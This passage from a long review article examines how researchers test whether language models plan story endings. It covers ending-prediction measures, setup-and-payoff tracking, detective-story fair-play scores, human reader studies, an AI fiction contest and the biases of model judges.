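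Sui and colleagues tested only stories of up to 5,000 words and make no claims about longer ones. They expect nearly every guess at the ending made from a novel's opening pages to be wrong, whoever wrote the novel. They suggest drawing a separate curve for each chapter, but that would measure whether a reader can guess how a chapter ends, which involves planning over a much shorter distance.

### How a detailed plan changed the endings

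Sui and colleagues also built a plan-then-write system to make endings harder to guess. A model first breaks a well-known short story into seven scenes and notes the technique used in each. It then adapts this list into a plan for a new story idea. The plan gives each scene's purpose, what the reader learns, what stays hidden and how the stakes rise. The model then writes the story from the plan. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so they had no other explicit plan.

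Each model wrote 32 stories with the system and 32 without it, from the same prompts:

| Model | Late-stage no-rate, direct writing | Late-stage no-rate, planned | Share of the gap to *The New Yorker* closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

The gap in mean no-rate closed further. Sonnet's mean rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's 0.765. GPT-5.2's smaller gain was not statistically significant.

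In the planned version of the bookshop story, the actor and the owner part without admitting any attraction. The owner then notices an error in her accounts: "She sat with the mistake for a moment before she fixed it." The no-rate stays above 0.85 until 85 per cent of the story is visible.

Leaving out the well-known story made no detectable difference, so the gain came from the later steps. However, the last prompt also told the model to sustain tension, and no experiment separated the effect of that instruction from that of the plan. The human check is another reason for caution, although the scholars read only six stories, too few to overturn the main result. Among those six, the planned stories had a no-rate 0.020 higher by the judge's verdicts but an estimated 0.095 lower by the scholars' verdicts.

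### Why models' endings are easy to guess

Models may be predictable partly because they keep writing the same kinds of story. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared synopses of recent films with synopses GPT-4 wrote from the same opening situations and genres. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis marked up to five turning points in each of 440 synopses: the opportunity that starts the story, the change of plans that sets the main goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. GPT-4 placed the first three about where human writers did, but its setback and climax came earlier.

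The annotators also classified each story by the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes. More than half of GPT-4's stories had the shape called "man in a hole", in which someone gets into trouble and out again. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6 per cent of the human synopses and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's. For stories in which the character's fortunes fall, rise and fall again, the figures were 9.3 and 1.7 per cent. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have pushed the model toward positive outcomes.

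An early climax could be a sign of poor planning, since a model that hasn't worked out what must happen before the ending may get there too soon. It could also come from training a model to be agreeable, which might lead it to resolve trouble quickly to avoid unpleasantness. Another of their experiments is more useful here because it gave GPT-4 a particular story shape to aim for in advance. The model produced the requested shape 54 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 71 per cent for "man in a hole", but only 33 per cent each for steady decline and "Cinderella" (a rise, a fall and a final rise). A bias against sad endings can't fully explain the low scores, because the model succeeded 67 per cent of the time with a rise followed by a sharp fall.

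Tian and colleagues found that planning a story's turning points made it more suspenseful. They compared three versions of each story: one from an ordinary outline, one from an outline that marked the point of no return, the setback and the climax, and one that took its setback and climax from a human-written film plot. When annotators ranked the versions, they chose the one with marked turning points as the most suspenseful 48 per cent of the time, the one with borrowed events 46 per cent and the one from the ordinary outline 8 per cent. The borrowed events sometimes made the plot illogical, as one would expect if nothing earlier in the story led up to them.

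GPT-4 is old, but later studies find some of the same habits. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared human stories with stories by eight models and found that the models more often give their characters a definite conclusion, while most human stories leave something about the characters unresolved. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), GPT-5.5's continuations of about 250 words averaged 4.56 for coherence and 2.41 for surprise, which was the lowest of the six ratings.

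Training can also make a model's wording more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small models write very short stories at several stages of training, and measured how surprising each token was to a model from the other family. Stories from the trained models were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising than the base model's in one family, and 24 to 25 per cent less in the other. These figures measure how predictable the next token is, not the ending, but they show that a story can become easier to predict without any change in how far ahead the model plans. Similar learned habits may also partly explain why Qwen guesses other models' endings well.

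### What a guessable ending can mean

A reader may guess the ending of the ferryman's story halfway through because they recognise a stock plot, but a firmly planned ending can be just as easy to guess if the writer doesn't want to hide it. Gabriel García Márquez announces in the first sentence of *Chronicle of a Death Foretold* that people are going to kill Santiago Nasar, and the book depends on the reader knowing this. If the ferryman's story opened with the daughter on trial for murder, its no-rate would probably be near zero from the first page, even if the model had planned every chapter in advance. A model that simply followed the conventions of its genre could get the same low score.

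A hard-to-guess ending is equally ambiguous. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the killer is the doctor who narrates the story, and few readers would guess it because Christie directs their suspicion elsewhere. Hardly anyone would guess the ending of the drifting version of the ferryman's story either, in which the lodger catches a cold and moves out. The no-rate is high in both cases, even though only Christie planned her ending.

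Sui and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension and note that a story can be both unpredictable and incoherent. They offer 100-Endings as a measure of tension, not planning, and their results show why it would measure planning poorly. Their models wrote more predictable endings without an explicit plan than with one, so a low no-rate doesn't generally indicate planning. A high no-rate doesn't either, because making the writer's sampling more random would probably raise it too.

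A surprising ending counts as evidence of planning only if the earlier text prepared for it. The preparation must be more than a detail that the model happened to use later.

### Scoring setups and payoffs

Yun and colleagues represent each link between a setup and a payoff in three parts: the setup, or "foreshadow", a trigger, and the payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is the disappearance of one of Sir Henry's boots from his hotel. The payoff is the revelation that someone stole the boot to train a hound to hunt him by scent. The trigger is a condition that must hold before the payoff makes sense. Here, the investigation must reveal that the hound exists and that its owner needs something with Sir Henry's scent. The trigger makes it possible to distinguish a payoff that comes too early from one that never comes.

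Their system keeps a pool of unresolved links while it writes. Let $X_t$ be the story so far, $C_t$ the pool, and $(F, T, P)$ a link with its foreshadow, trigger and payoff. Before each scene, the system selects the links that are due:

$$S_t = \{(F, T, P) \in C_t : T \text{ holds in } X_t\}$$

The system then gives the model the payoffs in $S_t$ as requirements for the next scene. After the model writes the scene, the system removes the links that the scene resolved and adds any new setups. This resembles the list of future requirements in NSTAgent, except that each item has a condition for when it falls due.

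For test material, Yun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 find setups and payoffs in human-written summaries of books, and used other models to reject weak pairs. This left 629 pairs from 148 books, with a median distance of 13 sentences between setup and payoff. (Thirteen sentences of a summary may cover several chapters of the book.)

In one test, researchers cut each summary just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. A judge model scored the sentence 1 if it implied the known payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.569 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.657, not much above the score for a neutral sentence. With the new system, they averaged 0.911 and 0.940. Much of this large gain may come from telling the model what should happen, because the system gives it the payoffs that are due as requirements.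 The scoring also gives little credit to a good payoff that differs from the one in the original story.

Another test measured timing. The model read a summary one sentence at a time and had to decide whether the payoff had arrived. GPT-4.1-mini was right to within three sentences in 58 per cent of cases when the prompt only described the open setups, and in 70 per cent with the new system. Its premature decisions fell from 235 to 166 but remained the most common error. Models often treated someone's preparations for an event as the event itself.

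These tests measure how well a model handles setups that a human author planted. To study planning, a researcher would have to apply the same analysis to stories that the model wrote from the beginning, marking every setup and checking whether it pays off. Even then, a high score could come from improvisation. If a revolver introduced early in a story is later used in a shooting, it counts as a payoff whether the model planned the shooting from the start or found a use for the revolver later.

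### Measuring surprise and preparation together

A few studies have tried to measure whether an ending is surprising but makes sense in retrospect. Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, cut 30 amateur mysteries just before their solutions and compared the original endings with endings written by GPT-4o and a small model. Annotators rated each ending's predictability and its "post-dictability", meaning how well it explains the earlier events without loose ends or contradictions. Endings were more likely to be voted most surprising if they had higher post-dictability, and less likely if they were predictable.

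The human endings received 58 of the 120 votes. GPT-4o also received 58, though it had two endings in each contest. It wrote them for openings written by people, so readers may find an ending impressive even when its writer worked entirely from someone else's clues.

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) come closest to a measure that combines surprise with preparation. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, they study detective stories, in which "fair play" means that the solution is hard to see coming but the clues give the reader a real chance of finding it. They prove that no single reader can both be badly misled by a story and draw the right conclusion from its clues as they appear. An ending can still be both surprising and well prepared, because the reader reinterprets the clues after learning who the culprit is.

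Their measure therefore uses two simulated readers. The "gullible" reader is a language model that takes everything at face value and ignores the possibility of tricks. The "know-it-all" reader knows how the writing model tends to continue its stories. To approximate it, Wagner and colleagues stop a story at several points, have the same model continue it 5 to 20 times from each, and count how often each suspect turns out to be guilty. For a story with $L$ paragraphs, the accuracy of reader $M$ is

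$$A(M) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[M \text{ names the true culprit after paragraph } i]$$

and the fair-play score is the know-it-all reader's accuracy minus the gullible reader's. Suppose that the know-it-all reader names the right culprit after 15 of 25 paragraphs and the gullible reader after 5. Their accuracies are 0.6 and 0.2, and the story scores 0.4. If the know-it-all reader does no better than picking a suspect at random, the story has no usable clues and the solution comes out of nowhere.

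This measure gives different scores to a drifting story and a well-concealed plan, which is an improvement on the no-rate. Wagner and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o and small Llama models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, using ten 25-paragraph stories from each. Surprise and coherence were almost unrelated across the stories (correlation −0.095). The know-it-all reader had no meaningful advantage in six of the ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of the ten by GPT-4o. Newer and larger models did not consistently do better.

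One version of the score uses human readers instead of the all-knowing reader, which allows a comparison with published fiction. Five of Christie's Poirot stories averaged 0.325 and 54 model-written stories averaged 0.127, but six of Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories averaged only 0.067. Conan Doyle often cares more about how someone committed a crime than who did it, so his low score is not evidence that he planned less than the models did.

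Resampling from the writing model can also help show when the model chose an ending. Suppose the culprit is each of four suspects about equally often in continuations from paragraph 5, but is the doctor in nearly all continuations from paragraph 15. The model probably settled on the doctor between those two points. If the culprit still varies in continuations from paragraph 20, the model probably chose late, even if the finished story fits together neatly.

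Early agreement is harder to interpret. The continuations may agree because the clues on the page are strong, or because the model nearly always chooses the same sort of culprit. Wagner and colleagues generally did not find this repetition in their stories. However, their instructions required a prominent false suspect, and a simulated reader with this information could identify the culprit almost perfectly. Some of the apparent preparation may therefore have come from the formula in the prompt.

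They also generated each paragraph separately and discarded the reasoning text after each one. If a reasoning model chose the doctor in its notes for paragraph 3, it no longer had those notes when it wrote paragraph 4, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well such models carry out an explicit plan.

Even a high fair-play score shows only that the text favoured the doctor before the revelation. The model may still have built the solution on a chance detail, as with the green cartridge. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the intended culprit and see whether the early clues change too, which none of these studies did.

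## What human readers can and cannot judge

The most direct way to find out whether an ending feels prepared is to ask people who have read the story. A reader of the ferryman's story can say whether the shooting came as a surprise, whether it made sense afterwards, and which earlier pages helped. These answers can support a claim about planning, but readers can't see the model's activations or, in many products, the outline it wrote first.

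### Running a reader study

The readers may be professional writers, trained annotators, or members of the public hired through a website. They can score each story separately or pick the better of two. Scores make it easy to compare many stories, but one reader's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Picking between two stories avoids that problem, but a reader may prefer one story and still think both are bad.

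In a test of planning, the questions readers are asked matter more than the format. Readers who only rate how good a story is may be rewarding well-written sentences rather than planning. A better question is whether earlier chapters prepare for a later event, for example whether anything in the first nine chapters prepares for a later shooting. If readers also mark the passages that do, the researcher can check whether several of them marked the same passages.

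Readers should also not know who wrote the story. In 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI published "A Machine-Shaped Hand", a story by ChatGPT. The novelist Jeanette Winterson admired it, and many other people hated it. Horst, in *Machining Friction*, suspects that both sides were reacting partly to the idea of a machine writing fiction, which made it hard to judge the story itself. Removing the names is not always enough, because readers may recognise a chatbot's habits, so a careful study also asks them to guess the author after scoring the story.

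Finally, the researcher has to measure how far the readers agree. One common statistic, Fleiss' kappa, compares how often pairs of readers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose three people read 18 stories and answer yes or no to whether the ending feels prepared. All three say yes to five stories and no to another five. They split two to one on the other eight, with four splits in each direction. Three readers make three pairs. In a unanimous story all three pairs agree, and in a split story only one does, so the average agreement is

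$$\bar{P} = \frac{10 \times 1 + 8 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{18} \approx 0.704$$

Half of the answers are yes, so two answers picked at random would match with probability $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Kappa is then $(0.704 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or about 0.41. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement, but these readers disagreed about eight of the 18 endings.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?*, a study of early chatbots, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight teachers, students and writers of fiction how they would judge the creativity of a short story. They condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. Three of these are whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt", whether the story takes turns that are both surprising and appropriate, and whether its parts form a satisfying whole. The rest cover matters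 like metaphor, clichés and setting, which have little to do with planning.

Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Three experts read each story and gave written reasons for their answers. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence plot summaries of the magazine stories. The stories averaged about 1,400 words.

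The magazine's stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's passed 30 per cent, or about four, and ChatGPT's passed 9 per cent, or just over one. All three models are now very old, so these figures don't describe current models. Even at the time they were weak evidence about planning, because a story could fail most of the tests because of its clichés and flat characters but still have a carefully prepared ending.

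The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41 across the fourteen tests. They agreed more on how many tests a story passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69, which supports using the total as an overall score for creativity. But a researcher interested in planning needs the result of the test on the story's ending, and a single result is less reliable than the total.

The test for endings also changed between the expert's proposal and the final list. The expert wanted to know whether the writer stops because the story has reached the moment it was leading toward, rather than because they are tired of writing. That depends on what the writer knew. The final version is about how the ending feels, which a reader can judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose to judge the finished story partly because nobody could observe a language model's process in an interpretable form.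 They also cite the view that a creative process leaves traces in its product. That may be true, but more than one process can leave the same trace, as with the revolver in the desk.

The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* discusses the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose human judges chose several winners that appear to be AI-written. The foundation behind the prize does not screen entries for AI. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said of the judges' choice that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know" (UnHerd, 2026). If the suspicions are right, models can now contribute to short stories that experienced judges prefer to those of human rivals. But a person may have supplied the plot, discarded many drafts or rewritten the last page, so the prize would be poor evidence of a model's planning even if we knew a model wrote the words.

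### Experts, the public and trained annotators

Ordinary readers cost less to hire than experts, but they may reward different things. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared how the two groups judged very short stories. They gave 60 people and 60 language models sets of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and asked for a creative story of up to five sentences. They kept 431 stories after removing those that were much too short or long, along with the work of one person who hadn't followed the instructions.

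Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience scored every story without knowing which ones people had written. Separately, 96 members of the public scored 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each story nearly the same score. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 for the students, depending on which quality they were rating, and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the public.

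Lay readers found the models' stories more creative than the human ones. The experts' ratings agreed more closely with automatic measures of novelty and surprise, on which the human stories did better. Lay readers' scores rose with features like word count, while the experts focused more on meaning. With only two experts, it's hard to say how far this holds for experts in general. Still, it is a warning for tests of planning, because lay readers might credit a model with a well-built plot when they were impressed by its elaborate prose.

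The experts were also much better at telling which stories came from a machine, so the readers with the most useful judgment are the hardest to keep blind to a story's source.

A reader who sees only one story cannot notice some faults, such as repetition across stories. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, whereas the most repeated five-word phrases in the people's stories appeared twice. The same could happen with plots. If a model has the daughter shoot the lodger in thirty stories out of forty, someone who reads one of them may admire the careful preparation without realising that the plot is a stock one. Readers in a planning study should therefore see several stories by the same model, or the researcher should check the batch for repetition separately.

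Training can bring readers' judgements closer together. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models in English and Chinese. Eleven annotators had to pass a test in which they criticised sample texts. They then trained for eight hours, in which they learned the scoring guide, discussed their disagreements over 50 practice examples and finally had their agreement checked. They scored each text from 0 to 3.

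The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference. If all three annotators have a preference, at least two of them must share it, so the two-out-of-three rule only removes pairs in which somebody gave both texts the same score. The one-point gap probably removes more pairs. These filters make the benchmark cleaner, but they also discard many of the close cases, so we can't tell from the finished set how often trained readers agree about an ordinary pair of stories.

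Readers also learn from their training what to value. Under this scoring guide, a text that is well structured and complete but predictable gets a 2, and a 3 requires real creativity and style. A story that patiently prepares for a predictable ending might therefore lose a point, so the guide is a bad way to look for planning, though it is a reasonable way to judge creative writing.

### Reading a whole novel

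Human studies mostly use short texts because reading takes time. Even with stories of about five sentences, Ismayilzada and colleagues had members of the public rate only 273 stories to save time and money. At 250 words a minute, a 1,400-word story takes under six minutes to read and a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours. Repeating the design of *Art or Artifice?* with novels would require 144 readings, or about 960 hours. At the $70 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the people who helped devise their tests, the reading alone would cost about $67,000.

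Models may also look best in short texts. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public test of AI against published authors using flash fiction (very short stories). In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) says that AI does best at this form and that its work begins to deteriorate as the required length grows. He chose flash fiction anyway because a contest is informative only if either side could win. His view of longer work is an opinion rather than a result of the test, but the stories that are quickest to read do leave the least room between a setup and its payoff.

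Showing readers only an excerpt saves money. They can judge dialogue and style from a single chapter, but not whether the plot is coherent. Someone who read only chapter 10 of the ferryman's story might complain that the revolver came from nowhere, and someone who read only chapter 1 would not know that it mattered. Showing both chapters helps, but readers then know where to look, and they still don't see the eight chapters in between, where the model may have lost track of the plot.

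Summaries preserve the order of events but distort how the story prepares for them. Whoever writes the summary already knows the ending and, out of 3,000 words about a house and its furniture, will probably keep the revolver because somebody fires it later. A detail that was easy to miss in the story then looks like a deliberate clue. A summary can also make a sound plot look broken by dropping a necessary step, as happened with the sleeping dragon in Sclar and colleagues' fairy tale. Synopses were good enough for Tian and colleagues to locate turning points, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a scene was there for the sake of the ending.

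A cheaper compromise is to have a few people read the whole story, pausing at set points to write down what they expect to happen and which details seem important. After the ending, they mark the passages that prepared for it. The earlier notes matter because readers who know the ending can see almost anything as preparation for it. If a reader lists a revolver as important in chapters 1 and 4, the text was creating an expectation. If nobody mentions it until after someone is shot with it, readers may be making the connection themselves, or the clue may be well hidden.

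### The Unslop contest

In 2026, the company Hyperstition held a contest for openly AI-written fiction. It had already published 5,000 AI-generated novels about friendly AIs, and it admitted in the contest announcement that "right now AI fiction sucks." Applicants had to explain what was wrong with such fiction and how they would fix it. The organisers told the chosen entrants that they had cut a hundred people in a first round and more in a second. Their message is quoted by Horst, an AI researcher and educator who reached the semifinal. These entrants got a paid subscription to Claude, or to another model if they preferred, and had until 30 April to submit a story.

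networked's discussion thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* includes the main rules. Entries had to be between 500 and 10,000 words, with "no human-written prose and no post-generation editing". Entrants also had to hand in their full harness, the system of prompts and programs that produced the story.

People still had plenty to do under the ban on editing. Horst's *Notes on building a fiction machine* describes a harness with seven agents. One invents characters by answering 35 questions about each of three photographs found online, and another checks the draft for physical mistakes. Horst never managed to fix one such mistake, in which a man makes a cup of coffee during an eleven-second wait. D. Bohdan, a finalist who answered questions in the thread, built a harness that took human input only at the start and then wrote the story in stages. It used generate-rank-select,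 a method in which the model produces many ideas, ranks them and continues with the best. A few dozen words of input visibly shaped thousands of words of story, and changing a few lines of the template could change the result dramatically.

People also chose what to submit. Horst's finished harness completed six stories, of which Horst thought two were good, and the favourite went to the judges. Suppose a harness writes a good story one time in three. The chance that six attempts include at least one good story is

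$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.91$$

If the entrant can recognise a good story, the judges will receive one about nine times in ten, even though the system fails on two of every three attempts.

The contest's final seems to have compared people who had done well in the earlier round at least as much as it compared single stories. The *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory*, on the website of Gwern Branwen, a writer and one of the judges, lists six finalists' files dated 6 June. Five of those six people also have a file dated 30 April, usually under a different title.

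The best contest entries received modest praise. Gwern wrote, "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them", and added that careful editing might make them worth rereading. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, which quotes Gwern, found the stories not especially good but also not slop, the usual insult for careless AI output.

Gwern was more struck that many of the stories could pass for allegories about chatbots, which most of the judges had missed on first reading. In "The Tallyman", for example, a supernatural debt collector speaks like a clerk, seems to feel regret, and cannot break its own rules. One person in networked's thread found no such message in the story and thought readers were supplying it. This person said that Senator McCarthy would have found the Communist revolution in half of the entries. Another commenter defended the allegory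 with quotations, but doubted that the model had thought it through in much detail. According to The Common Reader, small biases in a chatbot's personality may pull a story toward the same theme over many tokens and revisions, without any plan.

Careful readers who had the full text could not agree on whether the pattern was there, and those who saw it could not tell from the text whether the model had intended it. Readers face the same problem with a prepared ending.

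The contest can't isolate a model's planning because too many other things could have produced a good story. The entrant may have put the plot structure into the harness. The model may have written an explicit plan that the judges did not read, or the harness may have repaired a weak ending in a later pass. Picking the best of several runs could make luck look like foresight. The contest also didn't compare entries with the same model writing straight through, and the judges were looking for good fiction, as the contest intended. The harnesses and saved intermediate texts would be more useful to a researcher than the rankings. The researcher could see which plans a system wrote, change one, and run the system again.

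### From "prepared" to "planned"

If readers who don't know who wrote a story agree that its ending feels prepared, and they mark the same earlier passages, their agreement shows that the text supports the ending, but not that the model had the ending in mind when it wrote those passages. Readers in Bissell and colleagues' study often voted for GPT-4o's endings to mysteries that other people had begun.

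A researcher can test how much of the preparation readers supply themselves by giving them different endings. Half might read the shooting, and the other half a new chapter 10, written afterwards, in which the widow turns out to have killed her husband and the lodger is a detective. If both groups find their ending equally well prepared, the first nine chapters fit either one, and the readers' approval is little evidence that the model planned the shooting. If readers find the shooting much better prepared, the earlier chapters do fit it better, whether or not the model planned it.

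Negative judgments from readers are somewhat more informative than positive ones. If most readers say that a shooting in the story came from nowhere, and can't find any setup for it when they look back, the model probably didn't prepare for it, even if its outline included a setup. The model may still have planned the shooting from the start but failed to set it up, which would be forward planning without backward planning. Researchers need the model's drafts, reasoning text or activations to find out when it planned the shooting.

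## Language models as judges, and how scores rise without planning

Human readers would need nearly a thousand hours for a modest study of novels, so most researchers have a language model judge the stories instead. A model judge is cheap and fast, but its biases can raise a story's score even if the writing model did no planning.

### How a model judges a story

In rubric scoring, the judge marks a story on a list of criteria, such as prose quality and character, and the marks combine into one score. In a paired comparison, the judge reads two stories and picks the better one. Judges often favour a story because of its position in the prompt, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, once in each order.

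Another option is to train a reward model on choices that people have made. The simplest kind, which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained on pairs of stories, reads one story at a time and outputs a single number $r$. The model's estimate of the chance that people prefer story A to story B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the reward model assigns a 73 per cent probability to people preferring A. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Those choices come without reasons, so the model may learn to reward length instead of well-prepared endings. Before Fein and colleagues corrected their data for length, the longer story was the preferred one 65 per cent of the time. A reward model they trained without the correction strongly preferred the longer story in most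 cases.

A generative reward model writes a critique before it chooses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge can easily pick the right text for a bad reason, and ordinary training then reinforces the bad reason. Their remedy is a second model, which learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. If the judge's critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

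$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the key points about the ferryman's story are the revolver, the key, the threat and the shooting, a critique that gets two right, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. This score counts only if the judge's verdict is also correct. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks in the study, including LitBench. A judge of planning needs a similar check, because its judgment that an ending was prepared is unreliable if it's based on a clue that isn't in the story.

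### How often judges agree with people

Three benchmarks measure how often judges choose the text that people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Texts | Prompted judges | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench (2025) | Reddit stories by people, about 550 words on average | Best: 73% | Best: 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench (2025) | Texts by language models, in 51 categories | Average: 54% | Single-number models, average: 53% |
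| LongJudgeBench (2026) | A sample from WritingPreferenceBench | GPT-5.2: 53%; Qwen3-32B with reasoning: 64% | Not tested |

LitBench uses upvotes to measure what people prefer. The preferred story in each pair has at least 25 per cent more upvotes than the other, and its author posted it later, so it had less time to collect them. WritingPreferenceBench uses the trained annotators described in the previous section.

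Part of the difference between 73 and 54 per cent arises because the first is a best score and the second is an average. The ten prompted judges on LitBench averaged 67 per cent. But the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench also seem to be harder. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71 per cent on LitBench and 49 per cent on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, and o4-mini scored 70 and 57 per cent. WritingPreferenceBench excluded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt, so judges could not pick winners by spotting these faults. Fein and colleagues also chose the best of several prompts for each family of judges, and some of those prompts asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Predicting Reddit votes may be easier than predicting what a trained annotator will call creative. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found that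 the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

The reward models differ even more. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum as the test. *Beyond Correctness*, which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, tested existing reward models, including AceMath, which was built for mathematics. The gap between 78 and 53 per cent is therefore mostly due to whether the reward models were trained for the task. The 53 per cent is also a little doubtful, because the paper lists the same English average for AceMath and a much larger model, with identical scores in seven of the eight genres, probably through a copying error.

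The same paper's abstract gives a figure of 81.8 per cent for generative reward models, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two models scored 57 and 63 per cent. The averages also cover product manuals, slogans and other writing without a plot. On fiction alone, the prompted judges average 53 per cent in English and 66 per cent in Chinese.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench, presented in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, because earlier tests of judges used texts of only a few hundred tokens. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, but most of that length comes from research reports and scientific surveys. Half of the creative texts have fewer than 2,200 tokens, so we can learn little from the results about judging a novel. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement on the creative texts only from 53 to 57 per cent, left DeepSeek-V4-Flash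 at 58 per cent and slightly lowered GLM-5.1's score. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 47 to 71 per cent. Perhaps the qualities of a complete report are easier to write down than those of a good story.

All three benchmarks test whether a judge shares people's taste, which is a different skill from noticing that chapter 4 sets up events in chapter 10. In LitBench, the judges' verdicts were right noticeably more often when their explanations discussed plot, which is a small hint that attention to plot helps.

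### EQ-Bench and *The New Yorker*

EQ-Bench's creative writing test is one of the most widely used rubric benchmarks for fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 marks each story on 22 criteria, which combine into a score out of 100. Sui and colleagues also ran the rubric on the human stories from their study of predictable endings:

| Stories | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.88 |
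| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.04 |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.61 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 60.89 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 45.81 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that the rubric must be missing something, because they find it implausible that the models' stories are really better than those in *The New Yorker*. The magazine's writers typically spend months on a story and compete for space, while the models wrote each story in a single pass from a short prompt. The researchers suspect that the rubric gives high scores for what models already do well, such as writing fluent prose and following instructions, and they note that none of its 22 criteria directly measures tension.

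They may well be right, but their argument is weaker than it looks. If any result that ranks a model above *The New Yorker* must be an error, no test could show that models had caught up. The human studies they cite mostly tested much older models. Their own measure, 100-Endings, does rank the magazine first, but it measures how hard an ending is to guess, so both rankings could be correct about different things. The rubric evidently measures something, since it also put the three groups of human stories in a sensible order.

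The models' lead of three to five points is doubtful for two more specific reasons. One of the criteria is adherence to instructions, and the magazine's authors had no instructions to follow. Model judges also tend to favour text like their own. A preference for Claude's writing alone can't explain the ranking, since GPT-5.2 beat both Claude models, but a general preference for chatbot prose might. Blind comparisons of these same stories by expert readers would be much better evidence of their relative quality than the magazine's reputation.

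The rubric may capture some aspects of quality, but it seems to be a poor detector of planning. Giving the models detailed plans made their endings much harder to guess, but their performance on EQ-Bench stayed about the same. The leaderboard also changed its judge from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, which matters when comparing scores over time. It updated the rubric scores, but apparently not most of its separate ratings from paired comparisons.

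### A taste for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that GPT models could rate nonsense highly if it sounded literary. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a news agency report in The Star, describes his experiments. Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

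One of the most extreme versions, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", received a high rating. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently preferred the nonsense, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change a model's assessment of it, for better or worse.

These texts were only a few sentences long, and a judge might be less impressed by a whole chapter in this style. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are so different. Still, if a rubric added up marks for prose and plot, a writer could make up for a badly prepared ending with ornate sentences.

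*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) may help explain why this happens. It tested whether models could find the expressions that expert readers had marked in a text, using a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses expressions or picks the wrong ones. GPT-5 scored about 41 at finding novel expressions and 14 at finding expressions that don't work in context. Both scores were better than random guessing, which scored about 10 and 2. But a score of 14 means that GPT-5 either missed most of the bad expressions or flagged mostly wrong ones, so as a judge it could easily reward a strange phrase for being new.

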